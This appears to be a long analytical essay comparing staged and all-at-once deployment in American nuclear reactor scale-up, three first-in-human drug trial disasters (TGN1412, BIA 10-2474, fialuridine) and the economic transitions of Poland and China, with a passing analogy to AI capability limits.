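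Turnkey contracts made the evidence on costs less reliable. The manufacturers absorbed the overruns on the first large plants, so the costs utilities reported looked low, and Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre appeared to have finished on time and under budget. Utilities raised their estimates for new plants steeply in the early 1970s as more accurate figures arrived, at almost the same time as the first plants built without turnkey contracts opened.

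Larger plants cost more per kilowatt. The 1986 analysis found that a 25% increase in size would cut the cost per kilowatt by 12% if construction took no longer. But the larger size also lengthened construction by 18%, which added 22% to the cost. Multiplied together, the two effects make the larger plant about 7% more expensive per kilowatt. The analysis also found no statistically reliable saving from hiring a contractor who had built reactors before.

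Delays also grew. Plants with permit applications filed in 1966 took about seven years from application to commercial operation, while those with applications filed in 1970 were likely to take more than nine. Orders peaked in 1972 and 1973, when utilities ordered 38 and 37 reactors. In 1975 and 1976 together, they ordered seven and cancelled sixteen.

### The problem of the melting core

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this decay heat can melt the core. Experts were confident that in the older, smaller reactors, the containment, the strong building around the reactor, would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. Larger cores give off more decay heat, but the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment in proportion. In 1967 a task force led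 by the reactor safety expert William Ergen concluded that a melted core could break through the containment of a large plant.

This fault appeared only in larger reactors, so good experience with 200-megawatt plants could not have revealed it. Engineers found it by calculation before the core of any large plant had melted, but the Commission had already issued permits for many large plants. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core with water after a pipe broke, and nobody had tested such a system on a real core.

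The Commission had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s. It fell behind schedule, partly because the Commission moved money from it to a newer type of reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers preparing for the delayed tests tried emergency cooling on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the cooling water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had drained the model.

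The Commission first tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, because utilities were short of power and impatient for licences. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that limited the heat in reactor cores, which would force some plants to run below full power. Engineers finally finished their experiments on the test reactor in 1978 and found that the emergency cooling worked better than they had predicted.

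So the small model had exaggerated the danger and small reactors had made it hard to see, because neither resembled a large plant closely enough. The designs seem to have been sound in this respect, but the utilities were lucky, since they had dozens of large reactors running before anyone knew that.

### The cap of March 1973

On 5 March 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would accept no applications for plants producing more than 3,800 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 1,300 megawatts of electricity. The limit was part of a policy of standardising reactor designs. The staff study behind the limit, reprinted in the Commission's *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974), reported that proposed plants had doubled in size since 1965. Each increase had brought design changes that reviewers had to examine afresh, and manufacturers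 had little reason to standardise while every plant was bigger than the last.

The first formal version of the rule, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), appeared in May and set no end date, keeping the limit in place "until sufficient experience is gained" with larger plants. In December the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) barred applications for larger plants until at least 1 January 1979. It said it would give two years' notice before considering any, and that officials would first review the operating history of large plants. The rule had the same form as some recent proposals to limit AI capability until developers have shown adequate safeguards.

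The Commission's limit set a maximum reactor size and an earliest date for raising it, and gave officials evidence to examine before they did. But the maximum was roughly the largest size that utilities were already proposing. The first plants of the 1,100-megawatt class were only starting up in December 1973, so the rule prevented a further increase but did not address the increases utilities had already made too early. It also did not define what in the operating record would count as a reason to refuse a larger size.

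The limit seems never to have been tested in a real decision, because by January 1979 utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors of any size. Commonwealth Edison ordered two in 1978 under contracts that let it cancel for a negligible fee, and it did so ten years later. At a workshop in June 1979, Spinrad still cited the limit as an example of how the risks in one package can become too big to handle.

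### Was the speed to blame?

Morone and Woodhouse later wrote a book about the industry's decline, *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?*, and the diagnosis linked with their work is that reactors grew faster than people could learn. Taylor Dotson makes the same diagnosis in his published exchange with Hochman, *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?*, and adds that the mistakes caused mistrust, which helped produce an antagonistic regulatory system. Others blame regulation itself, inflation, or the accident at Three Mile Island.

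Inflation can explain only part of the rise. Montgomery and Quirk calculated that general construction prices and interest rates would have raised the cost of a reactor by perhaps 60% between 1972 and 1976, but it rose by 136%.

Regulation is a stronger candidate. Montgomery and Quirk concluded that bottlenecks caused most of the extra cost before 1970, and that opponents' interventions in licensing and the stricter rules that followed mattered most afterwards. A 1971 court ruling required the Commission to weigh every environmental effect of a plant, and within about a year 48 plants had been delayed. Opponents did not cause all of the delay, since the average wait for an uncontested permit also grew, from about 9 months for applications made in 1966 to 28 months for those made in 1970. One reason is that the Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its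 caseload grew about sevenfold.

These explanations overlap with the growth in size. The bottlenecks formed because so many utilities had ordered at once, and reviewers needed more time because each design was new. Some of the stricter rules, such as those on emergency cooling, reflected lessons learned after construction had begun, so builders had to apply them to many half-finished plants. The environmental ruling was unrelated to size and would have delayed smaller plants too.

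The accident at Three Mile Island happened too late to explain the collapse in reactor orders. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the plant stuck open. Faulty readings misled the operators into shutting off emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. The containment held and nobody was injured. The accident probably raised the cost of unfinished plants. Plants with General Electric reactors cost an average of about $1,400 per kilowatt if completed before the accident and $6,000 if completed after it, in 2010 dollars, though the later plants had also been under construction during the worst of the earlier delays.

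Slower growth in electricity demand did more than cost overruns to end reactor orders. Electricity use had been growing by 6% or 7% a year, but by 1975 the rate had fallen to about 3%. Utilities would have cancelled some reactors even if every one had been built on budget. The hurried increase in reactor size probably explains much of the cost overruns, but less of the decision to stop ordering.

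### France, Canada and Japan

France offers a test of whether constant changes in reactor size caused the American overruns, because its single state utility bought long runs of nearly identical reactors of the same size. If the changes were the cause, French costs should have stayed flat. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, argued in 2010 that they had risen substantially even there, and that nuclear power might become more expensive with experience. Later work disputes how much they rose. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* concludes that only the United States had a dramatic escalation, and that researchers had generalised from two countries with less than a third of the world's reactors.

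The later account is consistent with the view that standardising helps but cannot prove it. France also had a different regulator and far less trouble from courts and local opponents, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from keeping the size fixed. France overlapped its stages too, and began ordering in bulk in 1974, three years before the first of its standard 900-megawatt reactors ran. Overlap may do less harm when each new plant copies the last.

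Canada increased reactor size more slowly. It opened a 206-megawatt reactor in 1968, four of 515 megawatts from 1971 and four of 740 megawatts from 1977, and then planned another four at 515. In Japan, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, costs fell sharply after the first imported reactors and settled between $1,300 and $2,400 per kilowatt for plants begun up to the late 1970s. Costs rose again, to between $2,200 and $5,700, as utilities built units above 1,000 megawatts. Japan avoided the American delays, so this rise is some evidence against very large units.

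In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) compared seven countries that had built 58% of all power reactors. He found that costs, which had been falling, stopped doing so in the late 1960s and 1970s, and he attributes this to causes other than reactor size. The effect of size is still debated. In *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that reactors of any size can become cheaper if companies build the same design repeatedly.

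### How much an overlapping stage can teach

Overlapping stages still gave people some information, which let them repair or restrain what they had built. Owners at first held the 1,000-megawatt plants below full power as a precaution, and the cooling results led the Commission to limit the heat in reactors that were already running. But the lessons came too late to influence how many plants to order and how large to make them, and each repair cost more because so many plants needed it.

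Waiting would also have meant burning more coal. Oyster Creek took six years from order to operation. If utilities had run each size for two years before ordering the next, and each plant had taken six years to build, an 800-megawatt plant would have opened around 1977 and the first 1,100-megawatt plant around 1985, twelve years later than it did. Coal plants would have supplied much of the electricity in the meantime, causing the pollution that had helped make nuclear power attractive.

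A cheaper option was to limit the number of plants at each new size. If the Commission had allowed three or four 800-megawatt plants instead of dozens, the evidence on costs and cooling would not have arrived any sooner, but far fewer owners would have had to rebuild half-finished reactors when it came. No single utility had much reason to hold back while its rivals ordered. The Commission could have imposed this limit through its construction permits, just as it limited reactor size in 1973.

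## Three drug trials that went wrong: TGN1412, BIA 10-2474 and fialuridine

Drug regulators expect developers to finish a small stage and study the results before starting a larger one, which American utilities did not do. Developers test a new drug on animals first. In phase 1, a few people, usually healthy volunteers, take single doses that rise from one group to the next, and further groups then take repeated doses that rise in the same way. In phase 2, developers test the drug on a small number of patients, and in phase 3 on hundreds or thousands, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The human trials take roughly four to seven years.

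TGN1412, BIA 10-2474 and fialuridine all went through these steps in order, but all three trials seriously harmed participants. Animal tests had not clearly predicted the harm, which took longer to appear than the organisers had allowed for. The delay was less than two hours for TGN1412 in London, five days for BIA 10-2474 in Rennes and more than two months for fialuridine in the United States.

### London, 2006

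TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that attaches to a specific target in the body. Its target was CD28, a molecule on the T cells that help direct the immune system. The German company TeGenero was developing it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, and had chosen it because it activated T cells unusually strongly.

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital gave TGN1412 to six healthy men, minutes apart, and a placebo to two others. These eight were the lowest-dose group in a trial planned for 32 people, according to Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* (2007). Within two hours all six men on the drug were ill because their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. All six had multiple organ failure and were put on life support. They survived, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers,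 the New Zealand Herald reported.

TeGenero based the starting dose on tests in monkeys, giving the men one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had done the monkeys no apparent harm. Even this large margin relied on a dose having similar effects in monkeys and people. The antibody bound to CD28 equally well in both, but the cells responded differently. *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody design, reports that scientists blamed differences in how humans and monkeys produce CD28. It adds that they seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which must also attach to a cell for the T cells to respond.

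The monkeys' release of small amounts of cytokines had been a faint warning. The review *TGN1412* argues that it should have prompted more caution, and that the developers had done too few tests on human cells. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the British government's expert group, chaired by Gordon Duff, found no evidence of any cause except the antibody acting on its intended target. So the drug acted as designed, but far more strongly than its makers expected.

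One answer is to start at the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, which developers can estimate partly from tests on human cells. A 2007 European guideline adopted this method for drugs that seemed especially risky.

CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that Duff's group also wanted trials of this type to give the first dose to one person and then wait long enough for any reaction to develop. In London this would probably have left one man gravely ill instead of six, because the reaction was quick and affected everyone. If a drug harms one person in six, the first volunteer will be fine five times out of six, and the rest of the group will then take it. The wait also has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a reaction, and a gap of minutes was much too short for TGN1412.

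### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474, made by the Portuguese company Bial, blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Bial hoped mainly to treat nerve pain. Other companies had already developed about ten drugs of this kind. Several had disappointed, but none had caused brain damage. Bial hired Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, to run the first trial in people.

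Between July and October 2015, 48 volunteers took single doses that rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg, with no serious reactions. In the repeated-dose stage that followed, six people in each group were to take the drug and two a placebo, once a day for ten days.

| Daily dose | Dates | Total taken per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6–15 October 2015 | 25 mg | Nothing serious |
| 5 mg | 28 October–6 November | 50 mg | Nothing serious |
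| 10 mg | 17–26 November | 100 mg | Two people had brief blurred vision |
| 20 mg | 9–18 December | 200 mg | Nothing serious |
| 50 mg | 6–11 January 2016 | 250–300 mg | Five people fell ill, one of whom died |

In the BIA 10-2474 trial, the dose doubled from group to group until the last step, which multiplied it by two and a half. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which the French medicines agency ANSM commissioned from independent experts, argued that steps should instead get smaller as the dose approaches the range where harm is likelier. It also judged the planned maximum of 100 mg far too high. Animal studies had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely, but the first volunteers showed almost complete blocking at about 5 mg. A dose of 50 mg could therefore do little more to the enzyme than 5 mg did, but it could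 make the drug attach to other targets in the brain, and BIA 10-2474 was much less selective than its rivals. Developers of similar drugs had revised their plans as human results came in, but Bial and Biotrial did not.

The other problem was that the drug built up over several days. Researchers calculated from the volunteers who took a single 100 mg dose that the body removed half of the drug in about ten hours. At that rate, about 19% of each daily dose is left when the next one is taken, and levels soon settle at around 1.2 times those after a single dose. If removing half took two days instead, a figure chosen only for illustration, levels would reach 2.8 times the single-dose level on the fifth day and still be rising. In some of the volunteers on 50 mg, blood levels were still creeping up at the fifth and sixth doses. ANSM's experts suspected that the body's means of removing the drug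 had become saturated and that the drug had gradually built up in the brain. This would explain how people could tolerate 100 mg once but not 50 mg every day.

Biotrial measured drug levels in every group, but the protocol, the trial's written plan, allowed each new group to start based on measurements from two groups earlier. When Bial and Biotrial chose 50 mg, their latest measurements were from the 10 mg group. They did not yet have the results from the 20 mg group, which showed the first signs that levels were rising faster than doses. There was a case for going ahead, because repeated dosing at 10 mg had raised exposure to only about 1.7 times that of a single dose. The same ratio at 50 mg would give exposure equivalent to a single 85 mg dose, less than the 100 mg that others had taken safely. Bial's experts and ANSM's later disagreed about whether the drug had built up to a toxic level,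 and the government inspectors who examined the trial did not feel able to settle the question.

Those inspectors' report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), gives the fullest account of what happened next. On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day, one volunteer felt unwell, and doctors saw him four times before sending him to hospital that evening. Biotrial staff had acknowledged that the drug might be responsible, but at eight the next morning they gave the other seven volunteers, five of whom were on the drug, their sixth dose. By then the first man had been in hospital for more than ten hours and had got worse in the early morning, but nobody had asked the hospital how he was until a Biotrial doctor rang at about nine. The company and Bial suspended the trial that afternoon but did not inform the medicines agency until Thursday.

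The first man died. Four others had symptoms that ranged from headaches to impaired memory and balance, and two of them still had problems when they left hospital. The sixth person on the drug had no symptoms. Five doses had killed the first man, so the others might have fallen ill even without their sixth dose. But the inspectors considered it a major failing that staff had given that dose without first finding out how he was, and another that they had not told the remaining volunteers what had happened and asked whether they still agreed to take part. Biotrial firmly disputed the inspectors' conclusions.

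The protocol was little help that morning because it set checkpoints between groups but not within them. It required a pause before the next dose level if at least four of the eight volunteers had severe reactions of the same kind, although two of the eight were on placebo. It had no rule for when one volunteer went to hospital. No one in the repeated-dose groups started ahead of the rest of their group. Two volunteers in the first single-dose group had been dosed a day before the others, but a one-day lead would have revealed nothing in January. Someone would have had to start at least five days early to protect the rest.

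The local ethics committee had also reviewed the plan. Of the 72 drug trials it examined between 2013 and 2015, 55 came from Biotrial, and d'Autume and Duhamel worried that this familiarity could make the committee less vigilant. The committee had asked to approve revised information for the volunteers once the later doses were known, but Biotrial refused because its schedule was tight.

The inspectors still concluded that the trial had broken no rule in its design. The precautions introduced after the London disaster depended on how dangerous a drug looked beforehand, and BIA 10-2474 did not look dangerous. Bial had tested it on four species, and ANSM's experts saw nothing in those studies that should have ruled out human trials, though they thought the drug looked less safe overall than its rivals. Some monkeys had died or had to be put down, but at very high doses. A later review, *Enhancing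 anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, presents the same animal results as more worrying, noting weakness and poor coordination even below the toxic doses. A rule that requires extra care only with risky drugs depends on someone recognising the risk, and nobody in Rennes did.

### The United States, 1993

Fialuridine was a treatment for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection that can scar the liver and cause cancer. It resembled a building block of DNA, so the virus took it up when copying itself, which interrupted the copying. The best existing treatment, interferon, worked in only about a third of patients and had to be injected.

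In the early trials, patients took fialuridine for two or four weeks because researchers did not have enough long-term animal data to support anything longer. The virus fell to undetectable levels in many patients but usually came back, so researchers at the National Institutes of Health planned a 24-week trial. Fifteen outpatients took part, most of them from the earlier four-week trial.

For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects. After the ninth week they became steadily sicker, and three had stopped taking the drug by mid-June. On 25 June one of these three was in hospital with a failing liver, 17 days after his last dose. The researchers halted the trial the next day, but the damage continued. Of the ten patients who had taken fialuridine for more than two months, seven became severely ill. Five died, and two probably survived only because of liver transplants. None of the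 four patients who had joined two months after the others was among the seven.

Later laboratory work offered a likely explanation. Human cells built fialuridine into the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. A cell can keep working for some time while its mitochondria deteriorate, so a four-week trial could look safe after the damage had begun. Most animals did not show the effect, and *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* describes the toxicity as extremely specific to certain species.

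Doctors had seen earlier signs of harm but had good reasons to interpret them differently. When the body clears hepatitis B, infected liver cells die and release enzymes into the blood, so a rise in these enzymes, which would be alarming in other patients, can mean that treatment is working. Some deaths after the earlier trials also had other plausible causes. Three of the four patients who had taken two courses of fialuridine in one trial died within six months, but they also had HIV, other severe illnesses or had taken other medicines more recently. Another man, patient 4D, died four months after a 28-day course. He had had gallbladder surgery in between, but his symptoms were unusual, and the researchers discussed his death with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before starting the long trial. They told the new patients that the drug might have killed him, but the consent form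 did not mention death.

The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) identifies patient 4D as the first certain victim of the drug. It says the researchers stopped the next trial so quickly because of their suspicion about him.

Another clue came in spring 1993, when the drug company Eli Lilly gave fialuridine to sixteen healthy people and two of them had rises in liver enzymes. They did not have hepatitis, so the rises could not be a sign of recovery. Critics argued that Lilly should have halted every fialuridine trial. The Institute of Medicine's committee disagreed, because the two had taken only 10 mg each and did not feel ill, while patients had apparently tolerated 100 to more than 1,000 mg. Blood samples from the same study later showed that half of the drug took 28 to 30 hours to leave the body, not one to four hours as an older test had suggested.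 This meant that more than half of a dose would remain after a day, rather than almost none. But Lilly's researchers could not analyse the samples until the improved test was ready in June, which was too late.

An FDA task force recommended that researchers assume the drug caused any harm that occurred during or after a trial. The Institute of Medicine strongly opposed this because it would mean ignoring other information about the cause. Its committee also calculated that estimating the expected number of deaths beforehand and following patients for six months would probably not have prevented the long trial. It doubted that any reform, including its own proposals, would have changed the outcome much.

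That seems too pessimistic about one of those proposals, which was to consider whether the evidence justified enrolling a substantial group at once. Suppose three patients had started the long treatment and the others had waited about three months to see how they did. If seven in ten people fall severely ill, the chance that at least one of three does is about 97%. The trial would still have harmed people, and three months is a long wait for a treatment that appears to work. But most of the patients would probably never have taken the drug for long enough to be in danger, as happened by chance with the four who joined late.

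### Changes to the rules

After the fialuridine deaths, the Institute of Medicine advised at least six months of follow-up for any drug suspected of altering DNA. It also recommended independent safety monitors, particularly where an illness could hide a drug's side effects. The FDA proposed stricter rules for reporting harm.

The London disaster led to 22 recommendations for first-in-human trials and then to the European guideline of 2007. The guideline advised caution in raising doses after the first but gave little other detail on how to do it. The French health minister responded to the Rennes trial by tightening the conditions for approving first-in-human trials and ordering inspections of trial centres, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*.

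In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised the guideline to cover repeated doses as well. Developers now have to justify their highest dose, taking into account the dose at which the drug already has its full effect on its target. They are also expected to use results from people as they arrive, dose one volunteer in each group before the others, and set stopping rules in advance. One serious reaction that the drug may have caused should normally halt dosing, which would have prevented the sixth dose in Rennes.

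Developers still have to judge how far ahead of the rest the first volunteer should be, based on what they know about the drug. For TGN1412, a day's wait would have been ample. But before January 2016 nobody had particular reason to wait five days with BIA 10-2474, and in early 1993 only patient 4D's death suggested that fialuridine's harm could take months to appear. The revised rules should help most against quick reactions and against continuing a trial after an injury, and less against harm that appears later than anyone expects.

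### How often early trials cause serious harm

Disasters like these are rare. The Institute of Medicine called the fialuridine deaths "a distinctly rare occurrence" in a field with an otherwise exemplary record, and Duff said that clinical trials in general had an excellent record. These are experts' impressions, not measured rates. But d'Autume and Duhamel wrote in 2016 that the last known very severe accident before Rennes was the one in London, almost ten years earlier. One regional committee in France examined 72 trials in three years, which suggests that companies ran a great many trials between the two accidents.

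The small size of early trials also limits what a good record can prove. The Institute of Medicine noted that a typical early trial, with 20 to 40 patients treated for a short time, will miss most of a drug's harmful effects. A phase 1 trial that finds no harm mainly rules out harms that are common and appear quickly.

The Rennes trial also led developers to abruptly halt every study of drugs that block FAAH, including two testing a Pfizer drug in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Nearly eighteen months later, American and European regulators concluded that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without any similar injury, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

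## Poland and China: economic reform at once or by steps

A drug developer can stop between two stages of testing and lose little, because a half-tested drug harms nobody in storage, but people have to live in a half-reformed economy for as long as the reform takes. The strongest historical argument for acting all at once rests on this difference. Economists debated that argument in the 1980s and 1990s, when communist countries began to move from central planning to markets. Poland freed most of its prices in one day, while China took about fifteen years.

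### Half-measures in Poland

In a planned economy, officials set prices and told factories what to make. Prices were usually too low, so shops ran out and people queued. Poland's communist government loosened this system in two rounds, in 1981–82 and 1987–88. According to *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (Lipton and Sachs, 1990), planners cut the share of factory inputs they allocated directly from 70% in 1982 to about 10% in 1989. Managers gained more say over wages, but they had no owners to answer to and little fear of bankruptcy, so they agreed to workers' wage demands and bargained with officials for subsidies to cover them.

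In August 1989 the Polish government freed most food prices, although a rule it had adopted in April promised workers wage rises worth at least 80% of any price increase. Food prices rose 180% that month, wages followed, and by October overall prices were rising 55% a month. Either measure might have been tolerable alone, but together they helped turn high inflation into hyperinflation.

David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs were economic advisers to Solidarity, the trade union movement that led Poland's next government. In *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (1989), they proposed a sudden jump to a market economy and forecast that prices would be stable and shortages gone within months.

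Poland's new government took office in September 1989 and spent less than four months preparing for its all-at-once reform. It cut subsidies, tightened the wage rule and lowered the official value of the currency, the zloty, in steps. Poland prepared for the change in stages, as Sweden did for its switch to driving on the right.

On 1 January 1990 the government did the rest together:

- It freed prices, apart from about 5% of consumer goods and services, and raised the coal and electricity prices it still controlled by 300% to 600%.
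- It planned to cut subsidies by about 8% of national output over the year.
- It made the zloty convertible for trade, so that any importer could buy dollars at the official rate, and removed limits on the quantity of Western imports.
- It taxed state firms heavily if their wage bills rose by more than a fraction of inflation, and the central bank charged commercial banks 36% a month for loans.

Polish prices averaged 78% more in January 1990 than in December. By March they were rising 4.7% a month, and queues had all but disappeared. That rate still comes to about 74% a year, and annual inflation did not fall below 10% until the end of the decade. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who had made a similar case for speed in 1990, later judged that he had been partly right and partly wrong about stabilisation.

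Real wages in the main industries were 36% lower in March than in November, or 14% lower counting bonuses. Lipton and Sachs argued that this greatly overstated the loss, because wages in a shortage economy buy less than they seem to. Suppose that people's incomes would buy 100 units of goods at official prices, but the shops have only 80. People queue, or pay extra to a trader who has queued, until the time or extra money they spend is worth a fifth of the goods they get. The measured real wage is 100, but people are only as well off as they would be with 64 units and no queues. If prices rise by a quarter, people get the same 80 units without queueing, so their living standards rise by 25% even though the measured wage falls by 20%, to 80.

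Polls partly support this argument. The share of Poles who described the country's economy as at least "not bad" rose from 6% in September 1989 to 39% in March 1990. But the example assumes that the shops keep stocking 80 units, whereas Poland's official output fell by about a sixth over two years. It began to recover in 1992, sooner than in the rest of the region. Unemployment reached about 16%. By the World Bank's estimates, the share of Poles living on less than $4 a day rose from about 6% in the late 1980s to about 20% in the mid-1990s.

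### China's fifteen years

China's reforms began in 1978 in the countryside. Collective farms let households work their own plots and keep or sell whatever they grew beyond a fixed state quota. The practice started as a local experiment. By 1984 it covered almost every village, and the grain harvest had grown by about a third. In 1980 the government opened four special economic zones on the south-east coast, where foreign companies could invest on terms not allowed in the rest of the country.

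China introduced two-track pricing in industry. A steelworks still had to deliver its quota at the state price but could sell anything beyond it at the market price. Weber's *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021) traces this system to many local relaxations of control, which officials and young researchers studied and then extended. The relaxations began with goods that mattered least to heavy industry and moved towards steel and coal.

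Some Chinese economists thought the two tracks confusing and corrupt and wanted to free prices in one step. Premier Zhao Ziyang took up such a plan in 1986. Opponents persuaded him to withdraw it, partly by pointing out that state firms could not dismiss workers or go bankrupt. Such a firm has little reason to use less of an input when its price rises. It charges its customers more, and inflation rises with little change in what firms produce.

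In 1988 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, called for rapid price reform. People hurried to spend their savings before prices went up, and inflation that year reached almost 19%, the first runaway inflation since the 1940s. The government dropped the plan.

Weber treats China's 1988 attempt to free prices as a narrow escape from catastrophe. Supporters of rapid reform blamed the government for failing to control money and credit, which Poland controlled from the first day of its programme. The attempt therefore shows the danger of freeing prices without austerity, but not what would have happened had China copied the whole Polish package. It is also an example of a working gate, because the government saw trouble early and turned back before it had freed most prices.

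Reform stalled after the army crushed the protests of 1989. The government then freed the prices of grain, steel, coal and oil step by step in 1992 and 1993. Weber quotes the economist Barry Naughton, who described the planned economy by then as "an island surrounded by an ocean of market price transactions". Inflation rose to about 24% in 1994 but did not become hyperinflation.

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for decades. By the World Bank's count, about 88% of its people lived in extreme poverty in 1981, about two-thirds in 1990 and fewer than 1% in 2015.

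### The case for speed

Partial market reform can divert goods to buyers who value them less. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, analysed a reform that lets producers sell to private firms at free prices but holds sales to state firms at official prices. Suppose a tonne of steel is worth 180 to a state tractor factory, which may pay only the official 100. A private workshop that makes garden gates values the same tonne at 120 and offers 110. The steelworks sells to the workshop, and the country loses 60, the difference between the steel's value to the two buyers. Under full planning the tractor factory would have received the steel by order, and in a free market it would have outbid the workshop, so the partial reform gives a worse result than either.

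Lipton and Sachs saw the same problem in reverse in Poland, where private firms could get inputs from state suppliers only at very high black-market prices. They called the transition "a seamless web" because its reforms depend on each other. Without realistic prices, nobody can tell which factories should close, and prices cannot become realistic while subsidies and loose credit keep demand too high.

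Some people also profit when reform stays partial. Managers who bought oil at the subsidised domestic price could sell it abroad at the world price, and bankers could lend subsidised state credit at market rates. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argues that these early winners were a bigger obstacle to reform than the unemployed or pensioners, because they opposed both a return to planning and the completion of reform. Hellman compared postcommunist countries in Europe and the former Soviet Union, grouped by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business.

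| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| Upper intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Lower intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures, behind even those that had hardly reformed, as one would expect if the mixed state were the main danger. But Hellman grouped countries by how much they had reformed, not how fast. Hungary, which chose a gradual strategy and had started reforming under communism, is in the advanced group with Poland. Hellman also cautions that the figures cannot show cause.

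Lipton and Sachs argued that a new government can do painful things only at the start, before the public loses patience. They quoted a Bolivian minister who advised cutting off a cat's tail in one stroke, and they feared that if reform went slowly, workers, managers and officials in declining industries would combine to block it. Voters did lose patience in six of the eleven countries in Hellman's top two groups, and replaced reforming governments with parties that wanted to go more slowly. But the new governments kept almost all of the reforms. On the World Bank's scale from 0 to 1, only Bulgaria's and Slovakia's scores fell, from 0.9 to 0.8.

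Both sides can use this result. It suggests that the political opening was wider than Lipton and Sachs thought, but reforms may also have survived because they had gone too far to undo. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* describes irreversibility as the aim of both approaches. Fast reformers try to make their reforms too difficult for successors to reverse, while gradual reformers order the steps so that each one builds support for the next.

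### The case for steps

Those who favoured steps thought nobody knew enough to design a market economy in advance. A reform tried first in a few counties could be dropped if it failed, or extended to the rest of the country with evidence that it had worked. Weber describes China's gradual reformers as working from surveys and trials because they did not believe theory could supply a plan for the whole economy.

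Two-track pricing could also benefit some people without making others worse off, as *Reform without Losers*, by Lau, Qian and Roland, sets out in a formal model. Suppose a mine has to deliver 100 tonnes of coal to a power station at 50 a tonne, when the market price would be 90. If the government frees all prices at once, the station pays 4,000 more for the same coal and may have to raise its charges or close. With two tracks, the station still gets its 100 tonnes at 50. If the mine can dig another 20 tonnes at a cost of 70 each, it sells them for 90 and makes 400, and other buyers get coal they could not have bought before. The mine decides whether to dig an extra tonne by comparing its cost with the market price, just as it would if all prices were free.

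But the mine must deliver its quota. If it can quietly sell those 100 tonnes for 90 too, the power station doesn't get them, just as the tractor factory lost its steel. The same two prices can therefore leave nobody worse off or wreck state industry, depending on whether the government can enforce the plan. China's government largely could enforce it, but the Soviet government tried gradual reform in the late 1980s, while its authority was collapsing, and failed.

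The phrase "without losers" is too generous even for China. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, argues that people with access to state goods bought them at the low price and resold them at the high one. An official who diverted ten tonnes of the coal in the example would make 400. Bramall traces much of China's inequality, especially in wealth, to this trade. The resellers resemble Hellman's early winners, but they did not stop China from shrinking the planned track to almost nothing, probably in part because the government did not depend on them to stay in power.

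### A two-reform example

In *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland compared the two strategies when nobody knows how a reform will turn out. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates their main points.

A government is considering two reforms, freeing prices and selling state firms. Together they are equally likely to produce a gain of 100 or a loss of 80. If they go badly, the government can undo both and lose 60 instead of 80. Acting all at once is therefore worth 20 on average, halfway between a gain of 100 and a loss of 60.

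The government could instead free prices, wait a year and then decide about the firms. The half-reformed year brings a loss of 10. Suppose it shows reliably how the whole programme would turn out. If the news is good, the government goes on and ends up with 90. If the news is bad, it undoes the first reform, loses another 15 and has lost 25 in total. The average is 32.5, which is 12.5 better than reforming all at once.

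Each line of the next table changes one assumption.

| Change to the example | Value in steps (all at once: 20) | All at once becomes better when |
|---|---|---|
| The first reform reveals nothing | 10 | the first reform predicts the result correctly less than about 84% of the time |
| Undoing the first reform costs 50 | 15 | undoing it costs more than 40 |
| The half-reformed year costs 30 | 12.5 | that year costs more than 22.5 |
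| Opponents have a one-in-three chance of stopping a good programme | 13.3 | that chance is more than about 22% |

Staged reform works better when the first step is informative, easy to reverse and bearable while it lasts. In the last line of the table, the decision point between steps causes the harm, because early winners or impatient voters use it to end a programme that was working. All-at-once deployment removes that opportunity for everyone, including people with good reasons to stop.

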